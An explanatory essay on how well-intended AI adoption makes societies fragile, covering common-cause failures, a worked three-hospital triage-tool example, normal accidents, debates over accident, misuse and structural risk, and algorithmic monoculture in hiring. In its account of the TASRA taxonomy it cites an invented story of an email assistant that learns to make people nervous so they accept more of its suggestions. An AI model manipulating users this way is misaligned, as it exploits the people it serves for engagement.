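# How well-intentioned use of AI can make societies more fragile

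## What does it mean for AI to make a society more fragile?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can make a society more vulnerable to disaster even when the systems work as intended and people adopt them for good reasons. A hospital might buy a program that sorts emergency patients faster than its nurses can, and a bank, a water company and a tax office might make similar purchases. On an ordinary day, each of them gets a better or cheaper service. But if many organisations depend on the same product, or if their staff forget how to do the work by hand, a single fault can stop services that used to fail separately.

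This kind of fragility is mostly a structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations between actors. It differs from misuse, where someone sets out to do harm, and it doesn't require machines to seize power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that disruption by AI can be enough to make people lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply. Much of the theory of fragility is older than AI and comes from reliability engineering, finance and the sociology of industrial accidents.

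### Shocks and weaknesses

A shock is an event, such as a storm, a faulty software update or a sudden rush of patients, and a weakness is a lasting feature of the system it strikes. The same ice storm can bring down a power line in two towns, but only the town without a second line goes dark. *Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017), a study of very large investment projects, quotes the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb, who calls it excusable to miss a coming tsunami but inexcusable to build something fragile to one. Engineers can inspect a weakness in advance, but they can often only guess at the shock.

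A system is fragile if its losses grow faster than the size of the shock that hits it. A coffee cup survives a thousand light knocks against its saucer but breaks in one fall to the floor. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a disturbance, keep essential functions going and recover. A household with a torch, a camping stove and some tinned food is resilient to a power cut. Ecologists sometimes use the word more narrowly, and *Ecosystem antifragility* uses it to mean little more than a quick return to the earlier state.

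Fragility and resilience are not exact opposites, because how easily something breaks and how easily it can be repaired can vary separately. Ansar and colleagues compare an egg, a fuse and a diamond on both properties. An egg breaks easily and can't be repaired. A fuse also breaks easily but is quick to restore. A diamond rarely breaks, but nobody can repair it if it does.

Three terms help explain how a problem can affect many parts of a system. Tight coupling is a connection between parts with so little slack or delay that a fault spreads before anyone can step in, as between cars driving two metres apart at motorway speed. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one causes the next, as when a pipe bursts over the fuse box, the power goes off and the freezer thaws. A common-cause failure happens when several units fail at the same time because they share a component, supplier, input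 or flaw. For example, a power cut stops two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, adds that the units need only share a cause and can fail in different ways. Cascades and common-cause failures can need different remedies. A wall between the pipe and the fuse box would have stopped the cascade, but a barrier between the clocks would not help, because neither clock caused the other to fail.

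### Why harm accelerates

Harm to a fragile thing grows faster than the size of the shock. If L(z) is the loss from a shock of size z, then L(nz) > n × L(z) for any n greater than 1, so one shock of size nz does more damage than n shocks of size z. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, give the example of a large stone, which does more damage than the same weight in pebbles. The inequality holds only up to the breaking point, because once a shock is large enough to smash a cup, a larger one does no more damage.

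They also argue that small shocks must do disproportionately little harm to anything that has lasted. If the damage from a one-millimetre jump were proportional to the damage from a thirty-foot jump, a person would die within hours from touching objects and pacing the living room. The earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and buildings stand because the damage from each is practically nil and does not add up.

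Taleb and Douady formally define fragility as the slope ∂ξ/∂s, where s is the spread of outcomes on the bad side and ξ is the expected loss from outcomes worse than some threshold K. The slope is the rate at which extreme losses grow as conditions become more variable. They prove that, for something exposed to an outside source of stress, this sensitivity goes together with losses that accelerate as the stress increases. Averages are therefore misleading, since two cities can lose the same number of hospital days in a year and the one that loses them all at once can be far worse off.

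### Chains and backups

Reliability engineers start from two basic arrangements, which TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, illustrates with chains and dikes. In a series system every part has to work, as every link must hold in a chain. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, it works with probability 1 − Fᵢ. The whole chain works with the product of those numbers, so its failure rate is

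1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

An automated service is usually a chain of parts that must all work at once, including a model, a data feed, a cloud host, a network link and a login system. If a chain has 100 parts that each fail 0.1% of the time, the probability that all of them work is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The chain therefore fails about 9.5% of the time, nearly a hundred times as often as any one part. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, states that this formula assumes the parts fail independently.

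In a parallel system the parts back one another up, so the system fails only when all of them do. If the parts are again independent, its failure rate is the product of the Fᵢ. Shared causes of failure make a chain more reliable but a parallel system less reliable. If the 100 links all failed at the same moments, the chain would fail 0.1% of the time instead of 9.5%, which is an argument for standard parts from one good supplier. But if backups all failed at the same moments, the system would fail as often as a single part.

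Nuclear plants keep several emergency diesel generators in case one fails, but one batch of contaminated fuel can disable them all. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) reports 131 common-cause events among such generators between 1980 and 1995, including partial ones, and 1,346 independent failures. It also reports that complete common-cause failures became steadily rarer across all the types of equipment studied.

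### Three hospitals and one tool

Suppose three hospitals serve one city. Each runs its own triage tool, software that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Each tool is down on 2% of days, independently of the others, and a hospital closes its emergency department on days when its tool is down. The hospitals then replace the three tools with a shared one that is down on only 1% of days.

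| Hospitals closed | Cost that day | Probability, separate tools | Probability, shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.12% | 99% |
| One | 1 | 5.76% | 0 |
| Two | 4 | 0.12% | 0 |
| Three | 100 | 0.0008% | 1% |

Switching from separate tools to a shared one halves the expected number of hospital closures, from 0.06 to 0.03 a day, but raises the chance that all three hospitals close on the same day from 8 in a million to 1 in 100. That is an increase from about once every 340 years to three or four times a year.

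The harm values in the table rise steeply because a patient can drive past one closed hospital but has nowhere to go when all three are closed. With separate tools, the expected daily harm is 0.0576 × 1 + 0.0012 × 4 + 0.000008 × 100, or about 0.06. With the shared tool, it is 0.01 × 100, or 1, which is roughly sixteen times as high even though the city has half as many closures.

Whether the shared tool is better depends on how sharply costs rise when closures coincide. If two closures cost twice as much as one and three cost three times as much, the shared tool is better, with an expected daily cost of 0.03 against 0.06 for the separate tools. If two closures cost four times as much as one, the shared tool becomes the worse choice once three cost more than about 6.2 times as much as one. Below that figure, its better reliability makes up for the risk of all three closing together. If three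 closures cost 100 times as much as one, the shared tool could be down on no more than about one day in 1,600 to match the separate tools.

In one respect, the example understates the risk with separate tools, because real hospitals already share a power grid and internet providers. But even if a shared fault closed all three hospitals on one additional day in a thousand, the expected harm with separate tools would be about 0.16, still far below 1.

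No one has measured the figure of 100, but there is evidence that trouble at one hospital affects its neighbours. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two emergency departments next to a hospital group that had lost its computers for a month. Patient numbers, ambulance arrivals and waiting times all rose, and more people left without seeing a doctor. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, includes a study of cardiac arrests outside hospital, in which survival with a good neurological outcome fell from 40% to 4.5% at facilities near the affected hospital. One incident yields few such cases, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Criminals caused these outages, but the extra patients would have arrived at neighbouring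 hospitals whatever had stopped the computers.

### Why nobody needs to make a mistake

Each hospital in the example made a sound decision. Its tool is now down fewer than four days a year, compared with about seven before. Its managers can check that figure, and an auditor would approve of it. The new risk is visible only when someone looks at all three hospitals together, which is no manager's job. Economists call this kind of risk an externality because it falls on people other than the one who decides.

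Each hospital has a strong incentive to adopt the shared tool, even though a single holdout would prevent most of the expected harm. If one hospital keeps its old tool while the other two share the new one, all three close together on only 2 days in 10,000, and the city's expected daily harm falls from 1 to about 0.08. But the hospital that keeps its old tool closes on three or four more days a year than if it had switched, and its board would probably question the decision.

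A similar real case occurred in July 2024, though it did not involve a triage tool. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update of Falcon, software that hospitals had installed to make themselves safer, to millions of Windows computers at once. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. They probed hospital networks from outside, so they could count the internet services that stopped responding but could not see how well staff coped. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly related to patient care.

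*The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (Crutchfield, 2020) describes the same irony in finance, where instruments that firms invented to reduce risk produced it on a huge scale. Crutchfield, a physicist, argues more generally that growing complexity inevitably produces fragility. He supports this hypothesis with striking cases but concedes that it still needs testing.

### How efficiency removes slack

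Slack is whatever a system has beyond its ordinary needs, such as empty hospital beds, spare staff, stock on a shelf, or an hour between two steps in a process. It looks like waste on an ordinary day, so organisations seeking efficiency cut it first, but the system needs it when demand jumps.

Studies of permanent emergency department closures come close to measuring that value. Ridha, Steiner and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 papers in *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes*. In one comparison, a closure raised one-year mortality by 2.39% at nearby hospitals that were already nearly full, while hospitals with more room showed no significant change. *Drivers, adaptations, and public impacts of hospital closures* reports that, on average, neighbouring hospitals add few beds and spend less time on each patient. This makes them more efficient by the usual measures, but deaths within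 30 days go up.

The wider evidence is mixed. Ridha and colleagues also report that many of the harms fade within one to four years as hospitals adapt, and that one English region had fewer deaths after it concentrated emergency care in a large specialised unit. So concentration can raise quality, and societies rebuild spare capacity when they have years to do it, but a sudden software failure doesn't give them that time.

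*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) contrasts two American textile industries of the 19th century. The New England mills were huge, integrated and very profitable, but a fire, a flood or a slump could ruin them. The industry around Philadelphia was just as large but consisted of small firms, and when one failed, its workers moved to another nearby. Perrow, a sociologist of organisations, calls this arrangement modular because a failure in one unit does not spread to the others. Modularity did not protect against every threat, and both industries declined under competition from abroad and from cheaper labour in the American South.

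Variety in how organisations work is also a kind of slack. In *A blindspot of AI ethics*, Loi and van der Plas (2020) worry that if most organisations follow predictions that minimise error on past data, society will lose the unusual, inefficient practices that help it recover from surprises. They imagine Alexander Fleming following a program that recommends what to research, and so ignoring the mould that led to penicillin. Their examples are hypothetical and they offer no data, but the mechanism is the same as when a hospital cuts its empty beds, since both the practices and the beds look wasteful until something unexpected happens.

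### Normal accidents and the reply to them

The best-known theory of how such systems fail grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties together make some accidents unavoidable. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't follow. The other is tight coupling, which leaves no time to work out what is going on. Where both are high, two or more small failures will eventually combine and make the system fail, however hard everyone tries to be safe. Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *Normal Accidents*, explains that "normal" here means inevitable, not necessarily frequent.

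The theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow himself denies that Chernobyl and Fukushima were normal accidents. At Fukushima, the operating company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, trained its workers poorly and evaded regulations. Bad management caused the accident, and complexity and coupling only contributed. Perrow recommends modular design for systems that could cause catastrophes, and abandoning those that can't be made modular.

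Modularity also has a drawback. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) restates a dilemma from the theory: decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising does the reverse. The three hospitals faced this trade-off, because one shared tool is easier to understand and maintain than three different ones but ties the hospitals together.

The reply came from researchers who studied organisations that ran dangerous operations with few accidents. In 1984 Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying nuclear power stations, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which they came to call high-reliability organisations. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites the US Navy's own figures, which show that it lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These counts aren't adjusted for how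 much the Navy flew or how its aircraft improved, but a hundredfold fall is hard to reconcile with the view that such accidents are inevitable.

Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, list the habits that researchers associate with high-reliability organisations. Staff watch daily operations closely, treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, prepare to recover from failures, and let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses of AI, the people and the AI system together must function as a high-reliability organisation.

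No accident record can settle the dispute, because a long run without disaster does not rule out a future one. A more practical difficulty for AI in society is that high reliability is achieved within an organisation, while the weakness here lies between organisations. An aircraft carrier has one captain, one crew and a shared interest in avoiding fire. The three hospitals have separate boards, and the supplier of their tool answers to its own shareholders. Each hospital could adopt every one of those habits and all three would still close on the same day, because they depend on the same tool.

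### What AI adds to ordinary automation

Most of this also applies to other software, such as payroll systems, but AI differs first in its range of uses. One language model can sort patients, draft tax letters and write code for a water company, so a flaw in it can affect fields that never shared a supplier. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes this pattern, in which a few general-purpose models underlie applications in many fields, as "particularly vulnerable to cascading effects", and adds that AI in closed settings with few connections probably poses less severe risks. *Looking Forward* (2025), a chapter on the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), sorts their weak points into eleven layers, from power and hardware up through models and data to the agent. The upper layers depend on the lower ones, so engineers cannot secure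 any layer in isolation.

These structural arguments do not show that a given society has become fragile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, sets a useful standard of proof. Anyone who predicts a cascade has to show which functions actually depend on the faulty part and why the existing safeguards would not hold. Counting connections reveals little, because a small disruption in a critical service can matter more than a large failure in an isolated one.

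When new technology spread slowly, early users in effect tested it for everyone else. A hospital that bought a machine two years after another could learn from two years of faults. Customers get an AI service over the internet, and its supplier can change the model for all of them on the same day. The CrowdStrike update shows that ordinary software can spread a fault just as fast. But organisations use AI for more of the judgements that staff used to make, so a faulty update can affect those judgements too.

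Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a city whose hospitals bought three competing triage products might find that all three use the same model. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many separate decision-makers use the same or closely related models. The hospitals would appear to have diversified, but their actual situation would be close to the one in the right-hand column of the table.

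AI errors are also harder to foresee. Engineers write the rules of a conventional program and can usually trace a fault to one of them, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data and can fail on a case that looks routine to a person. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* argues that as AI components take on a broader role, operators understand the whole system less well and normal accidents become more likely. In the hospital example, the tool either works or is visibly down, so staff notice an outage and can send patients elsewhere. But if the shared tool stays up and ranks a certain kind of heart attack too low, all three hospitals make the same mistake until someone compares deaths across them.

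## How does accidental harm differ from misuse, and where does the line blur?

Researchers have often divided AI risks into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not want, and misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm. An outage of the shared triage tool would count as an accident. But calling it an accident explains only why the tool stopped, not why three hospitals had come to depend on it.

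### The older division

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which influenced much later work, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine-learning system, for example when its designers give it the wrong objective. The definition helped direct attention to practical engineering problems at a time when public debate focused on superintelligent machines.

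By 2019, people usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). A typical misuse is a criminal deceiving someone with a faked video, and a typical accident is a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing. People worried about misuse want to restrict access to dangerous tools and punish those who abuse them, while people worried about accidents want systems that engineers can understand and that cope with unfamiliar conditions.

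*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines an accident as harm that occurs even though developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. This definition excludes harm caused by developers who meant well but were careless. But one of its examples is the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, which killed seven people after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, treat Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases of organisations drifting towards failure. They argue that the companies building AI face the same pressures.

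### What the structural perspective adds

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system misbehaved. Their example is Europe's railways in 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which may have pushed leaders into war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended.

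Someone studying misuse asks whether the harm would have happened if a malicious person had had other motives or no access. Someone studying accidents asks whether it would have happened if an engineer had been more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a third perspective, which starts from the assumption that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

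They therefore ask how AI changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those incentives in turn affect decisions about AI. For example, AI might help a country find its rival's hidden nuclear missiles. The rival would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, for fear of losing them. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no weapon used it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, in which a harm is structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. By that standard the three hospitals are a doubtful case, because a single holdout would prevent most of the expected harm. In a city with thirty hospitals, one holdout would make little difference. Yet the incentives are the same in both cities, so it makes more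 sense to define structural risk by the incentives than by how many organisations would have to act differently.

### Krueger's case against the dichotomy

AI safety researcher David Krueger thinks that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse is harmful. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he focuses on existential risks, such as human extinction, and says he believes the large majority of them are structural. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, without accounting for the harm to others, unless regulation stops them. Calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, which absolves people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests malicious intent, but Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that most people are simply selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in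 return for a large benefit to themselves.

Many of the replies under Krueger's post dispute what "accident" implies. John Wentworth associates the word with industrial accidents, where nobody had dealt with a risk that was often painfully obvious. Steven Byrnes points out that the US president's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah reverses Krueger's argument, saying that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger concedes that this is a good point, but worries that blaming developers leads people to think greater care would solve the problem, when developers have incentives to be less careful.

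Byrnes also defends the distinction as a teaching aid. Newcomers often assume that anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe is thinking of villains, so they need a term for a disaster that the people who switched on the system didn't want. However, he agrees that some disasters would be neither accidents nor misuse. For example, two countries might each tell an AI system to win a war, and both systems might obey and kill everyone in the crossfire.

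Changing the vocabulary would not settle the matter. Rob Bensinger warns that if researchers spoke of "recklessness risk", a developer who didn't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else. Usage also varies between fields. Other commenters note that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident", while people in aviation still use it for any unplanned loss. Krueger's most useful contribution may be asking Bensinger whether "intending" an outcome means seeking it or merely knowing that it will probably follow.

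### Intended, foreseeable, preventable

"Accidental" runs together three questions. Did anyone intend the harm? Was it foreseeable? Could the deployer, meaning the organisation that put the system to use, have prevented it? A "no" to the first question settles neither of the others. Four kinds of unintended harm differ mainly in what the deployer knew or should have known:

| Kind of conduct | What the deployer knew | Example with a triage tool |
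|---|---|---|
| Innocent error | It did not see the risk, and a careful organisation would not have seen it either | The supplier assures a hospital that no neighbour uses the same model, and the hospital has no reason to doubt this false assurance |
| Negligence | It did not see the risk, but a careful organisation would have | The hospital never considers what staff will do if the tool stops |
| Recklessness | It saw a serious risk and took it without good reason | Nurses warn that nobody can sort patients by hand any more, and managers cancel the training anyway |
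| Indifference | It knew that others would probably suffer and gave this no weight | Managers know that their closures will overload a neighbouring hospital and regard that as the neighbour's problem |

Courts have their own definitions of these terms, which differ between countries. The four are listed roughly in order of increasing blame, but any of them can leave the same patients unable to get care.

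People can foresee a harm without predicting the shock that triggers it, as long as they can see the underlying weakness. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that safety engineers call such a weakness a hazard and distinguish it from the loss it can lead to. For example, a hospital can check whether anyone on the night shift could manage without the triage tool before the tool fails.

Foreseeable harm isn't always blameworthy. Every hospital knows that its software will fail one day, and accepting that risk is reasonable if the software saves more lives than are lost when it fails. Some deployers also have no real choice. A small clinic might see the danger of a shared model but find that every product it can afford uses the same one.

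### Harm without intent in TASRA

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms on the scale of a whole society by asking up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The answers lead to six types:

| Type | What the creators expected or wanted | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is primarily accountable for the technology | Not required |
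| 2. Bigger than expected | They expected no major effect on society | No |
| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major effect, but no substantial risk | No |
| 4. Wilful indifference | They expected harm as a side effect and allowed it | No |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals or others outside government wanted to do harm | Yes |
| 6. State weaponisation | A state wanted to do harm | Yes |

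Only one of TASRA's five questions is about intent to harm, although *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes TASRA as a classification by intent. Two others are about what the creators expected, so the scheme can separate harm that surprised them (types 2 and 3) from harm that someone foresaw and tolerated (type 4).

Critch and Russell illustrate the types with invented stories. In a type 3 story, an email assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about offending others, and a large part of the population gradually becomes distrustful. In a type 2 story, a chatbot gives sensible advice about stress and becomes far more popular than its makers expected. It often tells people to get some distance from what troubles them, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges together.

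The chatbot, like the triage tool, gives advice that becomes harmful when many people follow it at once. Critch and Russell give the example of a bot that persuades someone to visit Central Park on a lunch break. One person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies of the bot each persuade someone, the park becomes terribly crowded. They conclude that a system should behave more cautiously the more copies of it are running.

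TASRA's questions are mostly about creators, which limits its use for analyzing fragility. Much of the fragility in the hospital example came from the buyers. Even if the supplier had done careful work and warned its customers to keep a fallback, the hospitals could have ignored the warning.

### Looking further back for causes

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, is more concerned with where risks come from than with who created the technology. Kilian defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. The framework has three categories:

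- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing conditions that make AI more dangerous, as when commercial competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** run the other way, from the technology to society. Kilian's main example is the software that selects what people see on social media, which may have shifted political opinion towards extremes.
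- **Deleterious feedback loops** join the two. Companies hurry to keep up with one another, governments invest for fear of falling behind their rivals, and the investment makes the companies hurry more.

Kilian sees trust, power and incentives as underlying all three, at every level from the individual to the world. For example, an incentive inside one company can weaken public trust, and distrust between states can lead them to adopt untested systems.

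Kilian accepts that the categories overlap and that structural risk may be easier to understand as a perspective than as a separate class. That seems right, since pressure from competitors can contribute to both a crash and a cyberattack. The examples show that such causal chains are plausible, but they don't measure how often they occur. Finding a structural cause also doesn't establish whether a particular deployer foresaw the harm or could have stopped it.

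### How the MIT AI Risk Repository codes intent

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published frameworks in one database. Its March 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The database codes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, as unintentional if it is an unexpected one, and as "other" if the source leaves this unclear. In the current edition, 35% of risks are coded as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as other.

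These figures reflect how authors write about risk, not how often each kind of harm occurs. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, usually with a single coder, and did not record likelihood or severity.

The Repository's intentional category is also broader than misuse. It includes harms that result when an AI system pursues a goal, and intentional acts by people make up only about 23% of the coded risks in the Repository's breakdown. It also includes harms that are expected but not wanted. A company that knows its product will harm people as a side effect fits the Repository's definition of intentional, but Critch and Russell would put the same company in type 4, with no intent to harm. The two schemes can therefore give opposite answers about the same conduct, because the Repository combines intention with foresight.

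The balance between unintentional and intentional risks varies widely by subject. Among risks of overreliance, 58% are unintentional and 12% intentional, compared with 3% and 85% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Risks from competitive dynamics, where developers or states race one another, are split almost evenly, at 45% unintentional and 40% intentional, perhaps because the competitors choose to race but don't want the harm that follows.

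The same coding exists for past events. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Both sets of figures are only a rough guide because they rely on voluntary reports and automatic classification. They are a particularly poor guide to fragility, because a shared dependence, such as three hospitals using the same tool, produces no incident until the tool fails.

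### Hard cases

A company may ignore a danger because its rivals are moving ahead. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and that they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

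Nobody intended a death, but the danger of driving without that brake was foreseeable and Uber could have left it on. The decision is therefore better described as reckless than as an innocent error. The competitive pressure doesn't excuse Uber, though it explains why other engineers might have done the same and is a good argument for rules that bind every company.

Competitive pressure is a stronger excuse when one organisation's restraint would not remove the danger. If a bank refuses a model that all its rivals use, it may lose customers to them and leave the market as dependent on that model as before. But the bank can still keep a fallback for its own customers and tell its regulator what it has seen, so the pressure is only a partial excuse.

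A company can also avoid learning about the harm it causes. In Critch and Russell's story for type 4, employees warn that an automated system may be harming users, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. Outside auditors then find no fault, because the system is too opaque for them to analyse. If the managers could have chosen a system that auditors could examine, their ignorance is at least negligent.

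Accidental harm and misuse combine when an attacker exploits an unplanned monoculture. The attacker intends harm, but the people who created the weakness did not. The attack causes the outage, and the shared dependence determines how far it spreads. In the three-hospital example, disabling one tool does 1 unit of harm to the city if the hospitals use separate tools and 100 if they all use the same one. The attacker is to blame for all 100, but the hospitals could have prevented 99 of them by using separate tools, even if nobody caught the attacker.

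The danger was foreseeable, since criminals look for flaws in popular software, where one flaw opens many networks. Attackers may not control how far the damage goes. Kilian mentions NotPetya, malicious software that spread in 2017 to networks unrelated to its original target. Calling such an event misuse is accurate, but it can lead investigators to look only for the culprit.

Safety measures can cause the failure they were meant to prevent. Critch and Russell imagine a social media company that generates a large collection of hate speech to train a filter. The filter works well, but the collection leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred start using it. The company's good purpose may have made the collection seem harmless, but it could have foreseen what a leak would do and guarded the collection or deleted it after training.

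The CrowdStrike outage was a real case of this kind, since hospitals had installed the software for protection. Buying a well-regarded security product was at most an innocent error, though a hospital with no plan for losing its computers might still have been negligent. The supplier could foresee more. A company that can change millions of machines at once may not know which update will be faulty, but it can know that a faulty one will reach them all, and it can send each update to a small group first. The outages of November 2026 may be another case, if fixes for AI-found software flaws caused them.

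### What the distinction is good for

Sorting harms by intent helps people choose remedies. One commenter on Krueger's post compares AI with guns. Better safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, laws and security can reduce school shootings, and better international relations can reduce the use of guns in war. Krueger replied that the distinction was useful only in very limited contexts and that AI is very unlike guns. But the comparison holds for the triage tool. Testing can catch a software fault, and security can keep out an attacker. Neither would give the city a second tool or make anyone responsible for checking whether all three hospitals could close together.

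*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks by remedy in this way and concentrates on misuse and on misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. It explains that structural risks often need individual solutions and new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply. This is a reasonable focus for an AI company, provided someone else works on the other risks.

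The distinction misleads when people assume that nobody could have foreseen a harm because nobody intended it. Deployers can also foresee more as evidence accumulates. Twenty years ago, a hospital board might honestly have failed to imagine that one software update could disrupt hundreds of hospitals on the same morning. No board can say that now, because it happened in July 2024. A board may still decide that a shared tool is worth the risk, but it does so knowingly and has every reason to make sure its nurses can triage patients without the tool.

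## What happens when many decisions rest on the same few models?

Algorithmic monoculture takes its name from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. Organisations that share a model can similarly fail together. For example, a fault in a triage tool used by three hospitals could close all three on the same day.

### Why a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

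*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm when conditions are normal and the algorithm has no fault. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but that neither can see. A firm can ask its own staff to rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two staffs make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Total welfare is the combined true value of the two people they hire.

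The result depends on two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on that list. A firm that hires second then does better with a fresh ranking than with the list its rival has just used.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is more likely to have overlooked someone good.

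To see how these conditions lead to a loss, suppose one firm already uses the algorithm and the vendor slowly improves it. At first the algorithm is only as good as the other firm's staff, and that firm prefers its staff because their mistakes are independent. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some point in between, the firm would do equally well with either, given that its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, it would do better than this with its staff if its rival also relied on staff. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm, yet a slight further improvement makes each of them buy it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

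### A case with three candidates

The Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, makes the trap easy to compute. It gives a ranking π the probability

Pr(π) = φ^(−d) / Z

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ measures accuracy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional wrong pair makes a ranking φ times less likely. Let the true order be A, B, C, and let φ be 2 for the staff and 2.15 for the algorithm.

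| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, staff | Probability, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 4.1% |

Suppose A is worth 1 to either firm, and B and C are worth practically nothing. Total welfare is then the chance that one of the firms hires A.

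The algorithm ranks A first 59.5% of the time and the staff do so 57.1% of the time, so the firm that hires first gains by using the algorithm, but the firm that hires second can lose by using it too. When the algorithm has ranked B or C first, the same list puts A second only 68% of the time, because a list that ranks A below one candidate is more likely to rank A below the other as well. A fresh ranking by the staff, though they are less accurate overall, would put A above the other remaining candidate 73% of the time.

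| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring A | Chance that either firm hires A |
|---|---|---|
| Both use staff | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| One uses each | 45.8% with the algorithm, 43.4% with staff | 89.2% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.6% | 87.1% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If the rival relies on staff, buying the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring A from 44.2% to 45.8%. If the rival has the algorithm, buying it raises that chance from 43.4% to 43.6%. So both firms buy it, and each ends up with a 43.6% chance, down from 44.2% when both relied on staff.

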